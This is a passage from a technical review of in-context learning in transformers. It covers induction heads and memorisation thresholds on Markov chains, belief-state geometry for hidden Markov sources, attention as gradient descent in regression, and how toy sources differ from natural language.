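An induction head that wins the early competition is not safe. Above 94 chains, the models of Gibson and colleagues also went back to retrieval if training continued long enough. To date the return, they recorded when the training loss fell below the loss of ideal bigram counting, which no model can achieve without remembering something about the training chains. The interval between the appearance of the induction head and this point grew with the number of chains roughly as

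$$\Delta\tau \propto \frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^{2}}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

Near $K_2^*$, halving the distance to it would make the interval about four times as long. Above $K_2^*$, according to Gibson and colleagues, the model never returns to retrieval because the retrieval circuit lacks the capacity to encode and recall that many matrices.

They arrived at a similar figure by counting the chains each model had memorised. A chain counted as memorised if the model beat ideal bigram counting on its sequences by more than 0.001 nats per token, about the size of the chance differences in models trained on unlimited chains. When trained on more than roughly 256 chains, the models memorised only some of them, and the proportion fell steadily as the number of chains grew. A straight line through these proportions reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

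Both figures are extrapolations, and the proportions are themselves estimates of where each model would have ended up with further training. The loss was often still declining slowly when training stopped, so a model that seems to have settled on inference may still be changing slowly. The evidence for a limit in the thousands is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence that learning speed affects the lower threshold.

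### Where the explanations conflict

The three groups agree that retrieval has the lower loss on the training sources, that inference is available earlier, and that having more sources delays retrieval. Gibson and colleagues add that the two thresholds may explain why, in earlier work, the change from memorisation to generalisation looked like a race in some settings and like a capacity limit in others.

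Slowing the first layer's learning moved the threshold, even though the compressed size and loss of each strategy did not change. The loss–complexity equation gives no reason to expect this shift, though Wurgaft and colleagues could fit new parameters to accommodate it. The equation also assigns a single mix of strategies to each combination of training time and diversity, but near 94 chains the result depended on the random starting weights. They say that their account does not explain how gradient descent produces the trade-off.

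Induction heads can't explain every case of transient generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues also observed it on the urn task in one-layer transformers, and these models never form an induction head. The general argument about two competing circuits may still apply to them, but no one has tested it by adapting the two interventions to one-layer models.

The two accounts also make different predictions for very large training sets. With 10,000 Markov chains, retrieval would still have a clearly lower loss, so the equation predicts that the model would return to retrieval after long enough training. Gibson and colleagues predict that it would never return. The equation doesn't include a limit on capacity, so this disagreement may only mean that the equation fails for models of this size. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that extending the equation to all four strategies on Markov chains would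 be straightforward, and this would make the comparison more direct.

### How much depends on the set-up

The thresholds are not constants of the transformer architecture. Several changes moved the lower one by a large factor:

| Change | Number of chains needed for bigram inference |
|---|---|
| 256 entries per position instead of 64, with equal compute | 1,024, or 16 times as many |
| Slower learning of attention to the preceding token | About 2 times as many |
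| Identity of the chain supplied to the model | About 10 times as many |
| Two tokens in the vocabulary instead of ten | Almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains |

The effect of width depends on whether models are trained for equal steps or with equal compute. When Park and colleagues trained all models for 10,000 steps, larger models seemed better at inferring new chains, as Kirsch and colleagues had reported for another task in 2022. With equal compute, small models trained for many more steps and learned bigram inference more reliably than large ones. Park and colleagues conclude that larger models had seemed better because they learn more quickly per step. Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorisation in models with wider MLP blocks, which appears in their equation as a smaller $\beta$.

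Changing the form of the input can eliminate a strategy. Park and colleagues trained one set of models on tokens that each encoded the latest transition as well as the current state. These models could count transitions without first attending to the preceding token, and unigram retrieval disappeared from the map. When learned position embeddings replaced rotary ones, both bigram strategies appeared much later.

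The result for two tokens needs some care, because bigram retrieval and bigram inference make almost the same predictions there, on new chains as well as on training chains. A matrix over two tokens has only two free numbers, so 2,048 random chains lie about 0.02 apart in each. A context of 400 tokens contains around 200 observations of each row, enough to estimate that row's probabilities only to within about 0.03. Some stored chain is therefore nearly always as close to the true chain as an estimate from the counts.

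## Sources with hidden states and regression problems

In a Markov chain the tokens are the states, so a model can find earlier occurrences of the current context and count what followed. In a hidden Markov source, an unseen state changes from step to step, and each token gives only partial information about the state that produced it. In regression problems, the same input rarely occurs twice. Researchers can calculate the best possible prediction for both hidden Markov sources and regression problems, but counting exact matches doesn't generally produce it.

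### Updating a belief about an unseen state

Suppose someone tosses one of two coins out of sight and calls out the results. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. After each toss, the person swaps the coins with probability 0.1. To predict the next toss, a listener needs the probability that the first coin is now in use. A belief state, or belief, is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far.

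The listener starts with equal belief in the two coins and hears "heads". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first coin produced it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.64$$

The possible swap then lowers the belief to $0.64 \times 0.9 + 0.36 \times 0.1 = 0.61$. The probability of heads on the next toss has risen from 0.70 to 0.75.

One formula covers both steps. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ produces token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the belief after token $x$ is

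$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}, \qquad T^{(\text{heads})} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.09 \\ 0.05 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by the matrix gives (0.43, 0.27), and dividing by the sum, 0.70, gives (0.61, 0.39).

The belief in the first coin depends on the order of the tosses. It is 0.29 after heads then tails, and 0.38 after tails then heads. It also depends on every earlier toss, so the sequence of heads and tails is not a Markov chain of any finite order. The effect of a toss fades because each possible swap pulls the belief back towards one half. No run of heads can raise the belief before the next toss above 0.81.

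### Reading beliefs from the residual stream

If the experimenter knows the source, the formula gives the exact belief after every context. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this to test whether a trained transformer contains the beliefs. Their first source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. They fitted a linear map from the final residual stream, a vector of 64 entries, to the three probabilities that make up the belief.

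Each belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and the fitted map reproduced it. The map still reproduced the fractal when Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, every point collapsed to the centre.

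Shai and colleagues' second source repeats a cycle of three tokens: two random bits, then a bit that is 1 only if those two differ. Two contexts can imply different beliefs about the position in the cycle but the same next-token probabilities. A model could then predict the next token correctly without the full belief, but it would lack information needed at later positions. Shai and colleagues recovered the 36 possible beliefs from the concatenated activations of all layers, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered points correlated much more strongly with distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) than with distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

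A successful linear fit is weak evidence about what the network computes. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states and six tokens, then fitted a linear readout of the beliefs to the trained transformers and to an untrained one. The table gives the KL divergence between the exact beliefs and those read out by each fit.

| What the linear map reads | Tokens identify the state fairly well | Tokens are less clear |
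|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| The last four tokens | 0.027 | 0.011 |

A likely reason is that an untrained network with random weights still carries recent tokens in its residual stream, and for these sources a linear function of the recent tokens is already close to the belief. For Mess3, however, Shai and colleagues found that the error of the fit fell during training. They say they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out updates.

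Abdullah X ran such a test by replacing an activation with the average activation for a chosen hidden state and comparing the output with that state's token probabilities. When tokens indicated the state fairly clearly, this reduced the KL divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while inserting the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. The effect disappeared for sources whose tokens carry little information about the state.

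Shai and colleagues expect that a model with the lowest possible loss needs as many residual-stream dimensions to represent its beliefs as the source has states, which would be far too many for natural language. Some sources require far fewer. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers two agents that respond to each other's outputs and proves that if their states start out uncorrelated, the joint belief is always a product of two separate beliefs. For agents with 10 states each, a model can then store 20 numbers instead of 100. Transformers trained on such interactions developed separate linear representations of the two beliefs.

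### How attention approximates a recursive update

The exact rule is recursive, since each belief depends on the previous one. A transformer cannot follow it step by step over a long context, because a layer's output at one position can affect the next position only in later layers. The transformer can therefore take at most as many of these steps as it has layers.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead on the Mess3 source. Its attention head treats each token as a separate clue and adds up the corrections:

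$$\text{belief} \approx \pi + \sum_{s \le n} \big[ P(\text{state now} \mid \text{token } s) - \pi \big]$$

where $\pi$ is the long-run distribution of the hidden states. In the coin example, the first coin is in use half the time. The latest toss adds 0.114 to this if it was heads and subtracts 0.267 if it was tails. For every step further back, the correction shrinks by a factor of 0.8, because the coins may have been swapped since then. The table compares this sum with the exact belief in the first coin.

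| Tosses, oldest first | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Heads, tails | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Tails, heads | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Tails, tails | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Tails, tails, tails | 0.13 | −0.15 |

The sum is close when the evidence is mixed, but it overcounts evidence that points the same way. After one tail the second coin is already likely, so another tail should change little, yet by the third tail the sum is a negative probability. In the trained transformer, the MLP block maps these values back into the valid range.

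The measurements fit this account well. The attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and shrank with each step back by the constant factor predicted from the transition matrix. The values the head copied for the three tokens pointed towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections and differed visibly from the true beliefs. After the MLP block, they matched the true beliefs. The match with the sum was best for an intermediate range of token clarity. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP's step only as a smooth warping, without a formula.

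If the person swapped the coins with probability 0.9, a toss of heads would make the *other* coin more likely on the next toss, and the factor per step would be −0.8. The corrections would alternate in sign, but a softmax cannot produce negative weights. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore expected one attention head to be insufficient for Mess3 sources that behave like this, and single-head models did perform worse on them. In two-head models, one head made the positive corrections and the other made the negative ones, by copying values that pointed in opposite directions.

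### Recursion or a finite window

Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on 20-step sequences from hidden Markov sources. The entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average, and it stayed close to the exact value on sequences up to two and a half times as long. They regard this as strong evidence that the transformer learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position.

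In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one head on a single source with three hidden states. They found that it used a finite window, with its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens. They also calculated the best predictor that gives each of the last eight tokens a separate, additive effect on the logits. The trained network's output weights were almost identical to those implied by this predictor. The agreement improved as the predictor's window grew to about six tokens, then levelled off.

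The test on longer sequences cannot distinguish between these descriptions. With the coins, the separate correction from a toss shrinks to about 1% of its original size after 20 further tosses, so a model with a window of 20 tosses would predict almost as well at step 50 as at step 20. A proof in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) relies on the same decay to approximate the belief from the last $L$ observations alone. A sharper test would use a source where observations lose their influence very slowly, so that those outside any plausible window still matter.

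The models also differ in size, so each group could be right about its own models. A deeper network could do more than add separate corrections. The exact belief depends on a product of matrices, and the network could multiply neighbouring pairs first, then pairs of those products, combining eight updates in three rounds.

### When the source is unknown too

So far each model could learn the source's probabilities in training and had to infer only the current state. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed that language models have to infer both the source and its state. They model the training text as a mixture of hidden Markov sources, each standing for a concept. To predict how a prompt continues, a model trained on this text has to infer the concept behind the prompt. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024),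 in *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, give the formula for this prediction. It is the retrieval strategy's weighted average, with hidden Markov sources in place of transition matrices.

Suppose the tosses come either from the two coins or from one fair coin, with equal prior probability. Three heads in a row have probability 0.41 under the first concept and 0.125 under the second, so after three heads the first concept has probability 0.76. The next toss is heads with probability 0.80 under the first concept and 0.50 under the second. Weighting these by the probability of each concept gives 0.73.

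This average requires only the belief update. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) notes that all the separate sources can be merged into one large hidden Markov source. The concept then becomes part of the hidden state. This argument does not establish which circuit a transformer would use.

If the source is new, the model also has to estimate its probabilities from the context. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with random automata, which move between a finite number of states and produce tokens. Each automaton has an equivalent hidden Markov source, so the researchers used the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between guessing the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities, as a baseline. In the transformers, they identified heads that match several preceding tokens, like those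 for higher-order Markov chains. Such heads make sense here because a few recent tokens often narrow down the possible hidden states.

Dai and colleagues ran the corresponding test on 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 75 sources with four hidden states. As the context grew to thousands of tokens, the models' predictions in most cases approached those of a predictor that knows the source. No single classical algorithm matched the models on all the sources, but Dai and colleagues could rule out Baum–Welch because it learns much faster from short contexts than the models did.

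They then looked inside Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, and could read the exact belief from almost every layer. When the state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, patching in the belief from another sequence had no effect in the earliest layers but did in later ones. In a second model, OLMo-2-1B, they could read the beliefs, but patching failed altogether.

Patching the estimates of specific algorithms was more informative. When the latest token nearly identified the hidden state, patching in the bigram estimate changed Qwen's predictions accordingly. When the tokens were noisy, the same patch had essentially no effect, and an estimate based on the last four tokens worked much better. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models rely on finite-window approximations, even where a longer memory would lower the loss. In ordinary text the hidden states are unknown, which makes a model's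 beliefs about them harder to find. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for such beliefs, and only one candidate passed tests of both prediction and intervention.

### Regression prompts and gradient descent

In a regression prompt, the context contains inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, followed by a new input $x_q$. In the simplest version, $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where the hidden vector $w$ stays the same within a sequence and is new for each sequence. In 2022, Garg and colleagues made such problems a standard test by training transformers on them from scratch. Later that year, von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that attention can solve them by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

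The argument takes only a few lines. A learner that starts with $w = 0$ and wants to reduce the squared error

$$L(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

finds that the gradient at zero is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step of size $\epsilon$ against the gradient gives $w = \epsilon \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the new input is

$$\hat y = w \cdot x_q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_q \cdot x_i)\; \epsilon y_i$$

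Linear attention is attention without the softmax, so the weight on each value is the dot product of the query and the corresponding key. If the query is $x_q$, the keys are the inputs $x_i$ and the values are $\epsilon y_i$, the head outputs exactly this sum, $\sum_i \epsilon y_i (x_i^\top x_q)$, without having to represent $w$.

Suppose the context contains the pairs ((1, 0), 2) and ((0, 1), 3), the new input is (1, 1) and the step size is 1. The new input's dot product with each of the two inputs is 1, so the prediction is 2 + 3 = 5, which is correct because $w$ is (2, 3). If the first pair appears twice, the context contains no new information, but the prediction becomes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

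One remedy is to take more steps. With a step size of 1/2, the predictions after successive steps are 3.5, 4.25 and 4.63, and they converge to 5. With a step size of 1 they would alternate between 7 and 3 forever. Further layers can supply the further steps. If each layer subtracts its current prediction from the output stored at every pair, the next layer can apply the same operation to what remains:

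$$r_j \leftarrow r_j - \epsilon \sum_i (x_j \cdot x_i)\, r_i$$

Here $r_j$ starts at $y_j$. In the example, the stored outputs 2, 2 and 3 become 0, 0 and 1.5 after one layer. This assumes every pair can attend to every other. In a language model, a pair can attend only to earlier ones, so the steps no longer match gradient descent exactly.

The other remedy is to rescale. The repeated pair doubles the total in the first direction, so halving that total restores the answer of 5. Dividing the whole sum by a single number does not work for every new input. In general, the correction requires the inverse of the matrix $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which depends on the context.

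Unlike linear attention, ordinary softmax attention has weights that add up to one, so it averages instead of summing. Its weights are also never negative, but the new input (−1, 0) requires a weight of −1 on the pair ((1, 0), 2). A second head with opposite values can supply the negative part, as in the models trained on alternating hidden states.

### Which algorithm trained models use

The derivation proves that attention *can* take gradient steps. Researchers have since found constructions for other methods as well. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, list least squares, ridge regression and Bayesian averaging over several models. Ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal method if $w$ has a Gaussian prior and the outputs contain Gaussian noise. It adds a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the estimate small when there is little data:

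$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i$$

The example with the repeated pair separates the methods:

| Method | Prediction for (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 1 | 7 |
| One gradient step of size 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Two gradient steps of size 1/2 | 4.25 |
| Ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.25$ | 4.18 |
| Least squares | 5 |

Many prompts do not clearly distinguish gradient descent from least squares. If the inputs are random and equally spread in all directions, $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix in a long context, and a single gradient descent step of the right size nearly reproduces least squares. A good match between a model and gradient descent on such prompts is therefore weak evidence about which method the model uses. Prompts with few inputs, or with inputs spread unevenly across directions, are a better test,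 and so are interventions on the supposed intermediate results.

Later work doesn't support one answer for all models. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Akyürek and colleagues, which found that the method depends on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained 16-layer transformers and associated inference on new regression problems with the ridge solution. For problems from the training set, they found that the transformer's hidden states are mixtures of task vectors, each representing one problem, much as a belief is a mixture over a source's hidden states. Regression models can therefore recall training problems or infer new ones, depending on how diverse the training problems are, as with Markov chains.

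Gradient descent is probably best seen as a family of possible computations. A one-layer linear model can do little other than something like a single step of gradient descent. Deeper networks with MLP blocks can also rescale, combine several estimates or use the noise level, and two networks that make nearly the same predictions may compute them differently.

### Sources that change midway

All these methods assume that one rule holds for the whole context. If the rule changes, old evidence becomes misleading. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 90 of 100 tosses and someone replaces it with one that lands heads only 10% of the time. Even after 100 tosses of the new coin, the add-one rule gives heads a probability of about one half.

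Feder and Urbanke found that transformers trained only on unchanging sources adapt to a change about as slowly as a Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant source. In their sources, each token encodes the states of two independent Markov chains. After 256 tokens, they replaced one or both of the transition matrices. The models' loss closely followed the Bayesian predictor's before and after the change. At token 1,024, replacing both matrices still added 0.350 bits per token to the models' loss. This was about twice the increase from replacing one matrix, as the theory predicts for a model that treats the chains separately.

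Dudley and colleagues put changes into the training data. Each of their sequences contained 30 regression pairs, and the hidden vector $w$ changed once, somewhere between the 10th and the 20th pair. The best predictor considers every possible change point $k$, estimates the new rule from the pairs after $k$, and averages the results:

$$\hat y = \sum_k P(\text{change at } k \mid \text{context})\; \hat y_k$$

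They prove that a transformer can approximate this average. In their construction, attention first computes running totals of products such as $y_i x_i$. Subtracting the total up to pair 12 from the total up to pair 20 then leaves the sum over pairs 13 to 20. Separate heads fetch the totals for the candidate change points, and MLP blocks calculate the predictions and their weights. If the input already contains the change point, one such head is enough.

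The trained models behaved like the best predictor for the information they received. When Dudley and colleagues placed the change at pair 12, models without any signal of the change made large errors at first, recovered over several pairs and closely tracked the Bayesian average. Models that received the change point in advance matched ridge regression using only pairs from the current rule. They also predicted better just before the change, because the other models had to allow for the possibility that the rule had already changed.

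In one version, the new $w$ was nearly the negative of the old one, so the old pairs remained useful with the sign of each output reversed. The informed model matched a predictor that uses this relationship, so it does not always discard old data. Similar results held for sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. However, the experiments had only one change per sequence and compared predictions without tracing the circuit, so they don't establish that the models use the running totals from the proof.

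Gradual drift calls for a simpler adjustment. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study regression problems in which the rule shifts a little at every step. They show that gated linear attention, which can reduce the weight of older inputs, achieves a lower error than ungated attention. With a constant gate $g$ between 0 and 1, the one-step prediction would become

$$\hat y = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} g^{\,n-i}\, y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q)$$

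If $g$ is 0.9, a pair from 20 steps ago has 12% of the weight of the newest. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) reports that pretrained language models similarly discount older evidence when they update their predictions, although this doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Discounting wastes data when the source doesn't change, so the best amount of discounting depends on how often the training sources changed.

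## What toy sources leave out of natural language

Artificial sources make in-context learning measurable because they leave out most of the complexity of natural text. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that researchers typically study induction circuits in models trained only on synthetic tasks rather than pretrained on natural language. Some findings depend on these simplifications much more than others.

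### Six assumptions and the findings that rest on them

| Usual assumption in a toy source | Ordinary text | Findings most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The next token depends on the last one or few | The relevant word can be at any distance | Matching and counting as a full account of context use |
| A few interchangeable tokens | Tens of thousands of tokens, some far more common than others | Exact matching; theories of formation that treat all tokens alike |
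| Constant statistics within a sequence | Changes of topic, speaker and style | Equal weight for all earlier matches |
| One source per sequence, all equally common | Several overlapping patterns, some very common | Thresholds in the number of sources |
| A prior that the experimenter knows | No known prior | Claims that a model is close to the best possible prediction |
| No facts to store apart from the sources' probabilities | Many facts about the world | A clean division between inference and retrieval |

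Some experiments relax one or two of these assumptions, for example by changing the source midway, but none of the sources described so far relaxes them all.

The most obvious gap is the toy sources' short order, meaning that each symbol depends on only the few before it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A rule that conditions on only the last two words, "city in", can't use "London" to predict the next word. Longer contexts rarely recur even in a very large corpus, so the paper puts the practical limit for counting word sequences at four or five words.

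Contexts repeat much less often when the vocabulary is large. With 10 tokens there are 100 possible two-token contexts, so each appears about five times on average in a sequence of 512 tokens. With 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible contexts. Real text repeats itself far more than a random sequence, but most of its specific contexts still have no earlier match.

A large vocabulary also rules out the vectors used in the written-out circuits, which have a separate entry for every token. The two-layer language models in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but only 768 entries per position. Tokens in such a model must share entries, so a query for one token can partly match the key of another.

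Chains with independent rows also leave out regularities that documents share, such as similar words having similar continuations. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as having its own function from context to next token. Without further assumptions about these functions, a model trained on many documents cannot learn at a faster rate than an n-gram estimator, which counts short sequences of tokens. A language model's advantage over this estimator must therefore come from the shared regularities.

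A model's stored facts make a good score harder to interpret. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) separates tasks a model can answer from the query and its stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, from tasks that depend on the content of a passage. If a few examples help a model name capitals, the examples may only have shown it which stored fact to give.

Models also combine knowledge from the context with knowledge stored in their weights, even when they don't need to. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that nine models drew up to 30% of the knowledge in their answers from their weights, although they had a relevant context that agreed with it. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when the context contradicts stored knowledge, long-context models increasingly rely on stored knowledge as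 the context gets longer. One plausible reason is that a longer text contains more material unrelated to the question. Markov sequences don't have this problem, because every earlier occurrence of the current token is informative.

### How well n-gram rules describe a language model

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measures how much of a language model's output can be reproduced with simple counts. The counts come from the training data rather than the context, so the comparison tests what the model's weights store. Each rule predicts the next token from counts of what followed up to seven recent tokens, and it can keep a token, drop it or treat it as a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed that exact phrase in the training data. Another drops "tired" and looks up what followed "the dog". A third treats "tired" as a wildcard and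 looks up what followed "the", any one token, and "dog".

Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. The table shows how often a rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same token, on text held out from training.

| Rules, using up to seven tokens | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
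|---|---|---|
| Always the longest recent context found in the training data | 57% | 44% |
| Best recent context of any length | 66% | 53% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71% | 58% |
| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 78% | 65% |

In every row except the top one, Nguyen compared the rules with the model's prediction for each token and chose the one that fit best. The largest set contains 378 rules. Choosing by a different distance measure raises the bottom row to 79% and 68%, the paper's headline figures. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it does not determine in advance which rule will fit.

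With enough arbitrary rules, there would always be one that predicted the right token, so Nguyen also compared the whole distributions. Matching the model's prediction would mean moving 27% of the best rule's probability to other tokens on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia, compared with 47% and 60% for the single fixed rule in the top row. The larger rule sets fit the model better, but still not closely.

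Only the top row is a fair test of prediction. On Wikipedia, its rule agreed with the model 43% of the time with up to three tokens of context and 44% with up to seven, so longer exact contexts hardly helped. Dropping tokens and using wildcards helped more, which suggests that the useful words are often not next to each other. Some of that gain, though, must come from having more rules to choose from.

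The rules fitted best where five models trained on the same data in different orders agreed, and poorly where they disagreed. The models often agreed on common contexts, but also on some rare ones. Nguyen doubts that such rules could account for how a model responds to a request like writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. The rules use only seven tokens of context and counts from training, so they miss anything introduced earlier in the text, such as a new character's name, and leave out in-context learning altogether.

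A larger model may depart more from any one fixed rule while some rule in a large set still fits each prediction. This could explain why two results on model size seem to conflict. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared models' predictions with a single rule based on five-word sequences from Wikipedia. The rank correlation fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. In Nguyen's Wikipedia experiments, agreement with the best rule from a large set rose slightly, from 64% at 160 million parameters to 65% at 1.4 billion.

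During training, language models go through stages that resemble those of models trained on Markov chains. Nguyen found that a model's predictions first moved closer to the rules that use up to four tokens of context and later moved away from them, while continuing to move closer to rules that use six or seven. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a similar progression in three architectures. It finds that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning account for most of the models' behaviour throughout training.

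These stages resemble those on Markov chains less than they seem to, because they involve counts from the whole training corpus rather than from the context. A model could therefore pass through them without an induction head.

### Bursts and uneven frequencies

A rare word that has just occurred in a text is likely to occur again soon, a property called burstiness. Word frequencies are also very uneven. They roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the item of rank $x$ has probability

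$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1 for natural languages. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested the effect of both properties with images instead of words.

Each training sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then another image for the model to label. In the basic version, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label. In bursty sequences, the final character had appeared three times in the context, so the model could copy the label from there instead. To find out which strategy the model had learned, Chan and colleagues tested it on new characters with arbitrary labels, and on familiar characters that did not appear in the context.

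A larger share of bursty sequences improved results on new characters and worsened results on memorised ones. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many classes. It also became stronger when each class had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned to use the context on this data.

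When all classes were equally common, models learned to do well on new characters at the expense of remembering the training classes, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues then made the frequencies of 12,800 classes uneven. At $\alpha = 1$, models did well on new characters and also remembered the ten most common classes, which made up about 29% of the data, compared with less than 0.1% when all classes are equally common. The models never memorised the rare classes. The best value of $\alpha$ may differ for other training set-ups, and Chan and colleagues did not test text.

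The Markov experiments are at one extreme on both properties. Each sequence comes from a single chain, so it is one long burst, and all chains are equally common. If some chains were much more common than others, a model might recall those and infer the rest from context, and there might be no single number of chains at which it changes strategy.

### Repeated pairs in text

Aoyama and colleagues looked for the conditions under which induction heads form on text-like data. They measured two quantities. The frequency $P_A$ is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A that had a different token, B, after it. The reliability $P_B$ is how often B then follows again. They generated sequences from the bigram counts of web text, adjusted both quantities, and trained 60 two-layer models. The fitted boundary between models with and without induction heads was

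$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although 3% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on nine artificial transition matrices over 10,000 tokens. By their main measure, induction heads formed only when the next token depended on the current one and the data had enough repetition. Uneven token frequencies and categories of similar tokens mattered only when the amount of repetition was borderline. In that case, the only matrix that produced induction heads had both.

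These results are encouraging for the Markov experiments because toy chains meet the condition that mattered most, a dependable link between a token and its successor. The properties that toy chains lack determined the outcome only in marginal cases.

### Parallel phrases

Repeated pairs do not fully explain how language models use examples in a prompt. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within the same passage. One example contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". Copying the earlier year would give the wrong answer, but the earlier phrase still shows that a year comes next.

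To find such pairs automatically, they trained GPT-2 Small for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this improved its prediction of the last token in the later phrase. They then replaced those last tokens with random ones and continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text. Finally, they tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the input, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

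| Tokens replaced in the training text | Average fall in accuracy above chance |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context but are not in parallel phrases | 18% |
| Ends of parallel phrases, except repeated pairs | 38% |
| Ends of all parallel phrases | 51% |

When Chen and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on each task, those trained without parallel phrases did about as well as those trained with random replacements. So removing parallel phrases had hurt the models' ability to learn from the prompt, not their ability to do the tasks. Accuracy on the copying task fell by 82% even when the repeated pairs were kept, so practice on looser patterns evidently supports exact copying too.

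The method has a weakness, because putting a random token at the end of a predictable phrase both removes a useful example and teaches the model that the context is misleading. Replacing other context-dependent tokens partly controls for this, and it did much less damage. The models had also learned to use examples before the experiment began, so the results are better evidence of what maintains the ability than of what creates it.

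Markov chains contain no parallel phrases, because two tokens either match exactly or don't match at all. An induction head that compared categories instead of tokens could handle some of the parallel phrases in natural language. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so such a head would also have to work over long distances.

### Topics, automata and grammars

In the tutorial slides *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, Makkuva argues for sources simple enough to analyse mathematically but rich enough to suggest practical improvements. Besides Markov chains, the slides cover topic models, automata and grammars, each of which includes something that Markov chains leave out.

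A topic model gives each document its own mix of topics. For every word, it draws a topic from the mix and then a word from that topic, so several sources are active in the same document. But word order carries no information, so a model can use only the word counts in its context.

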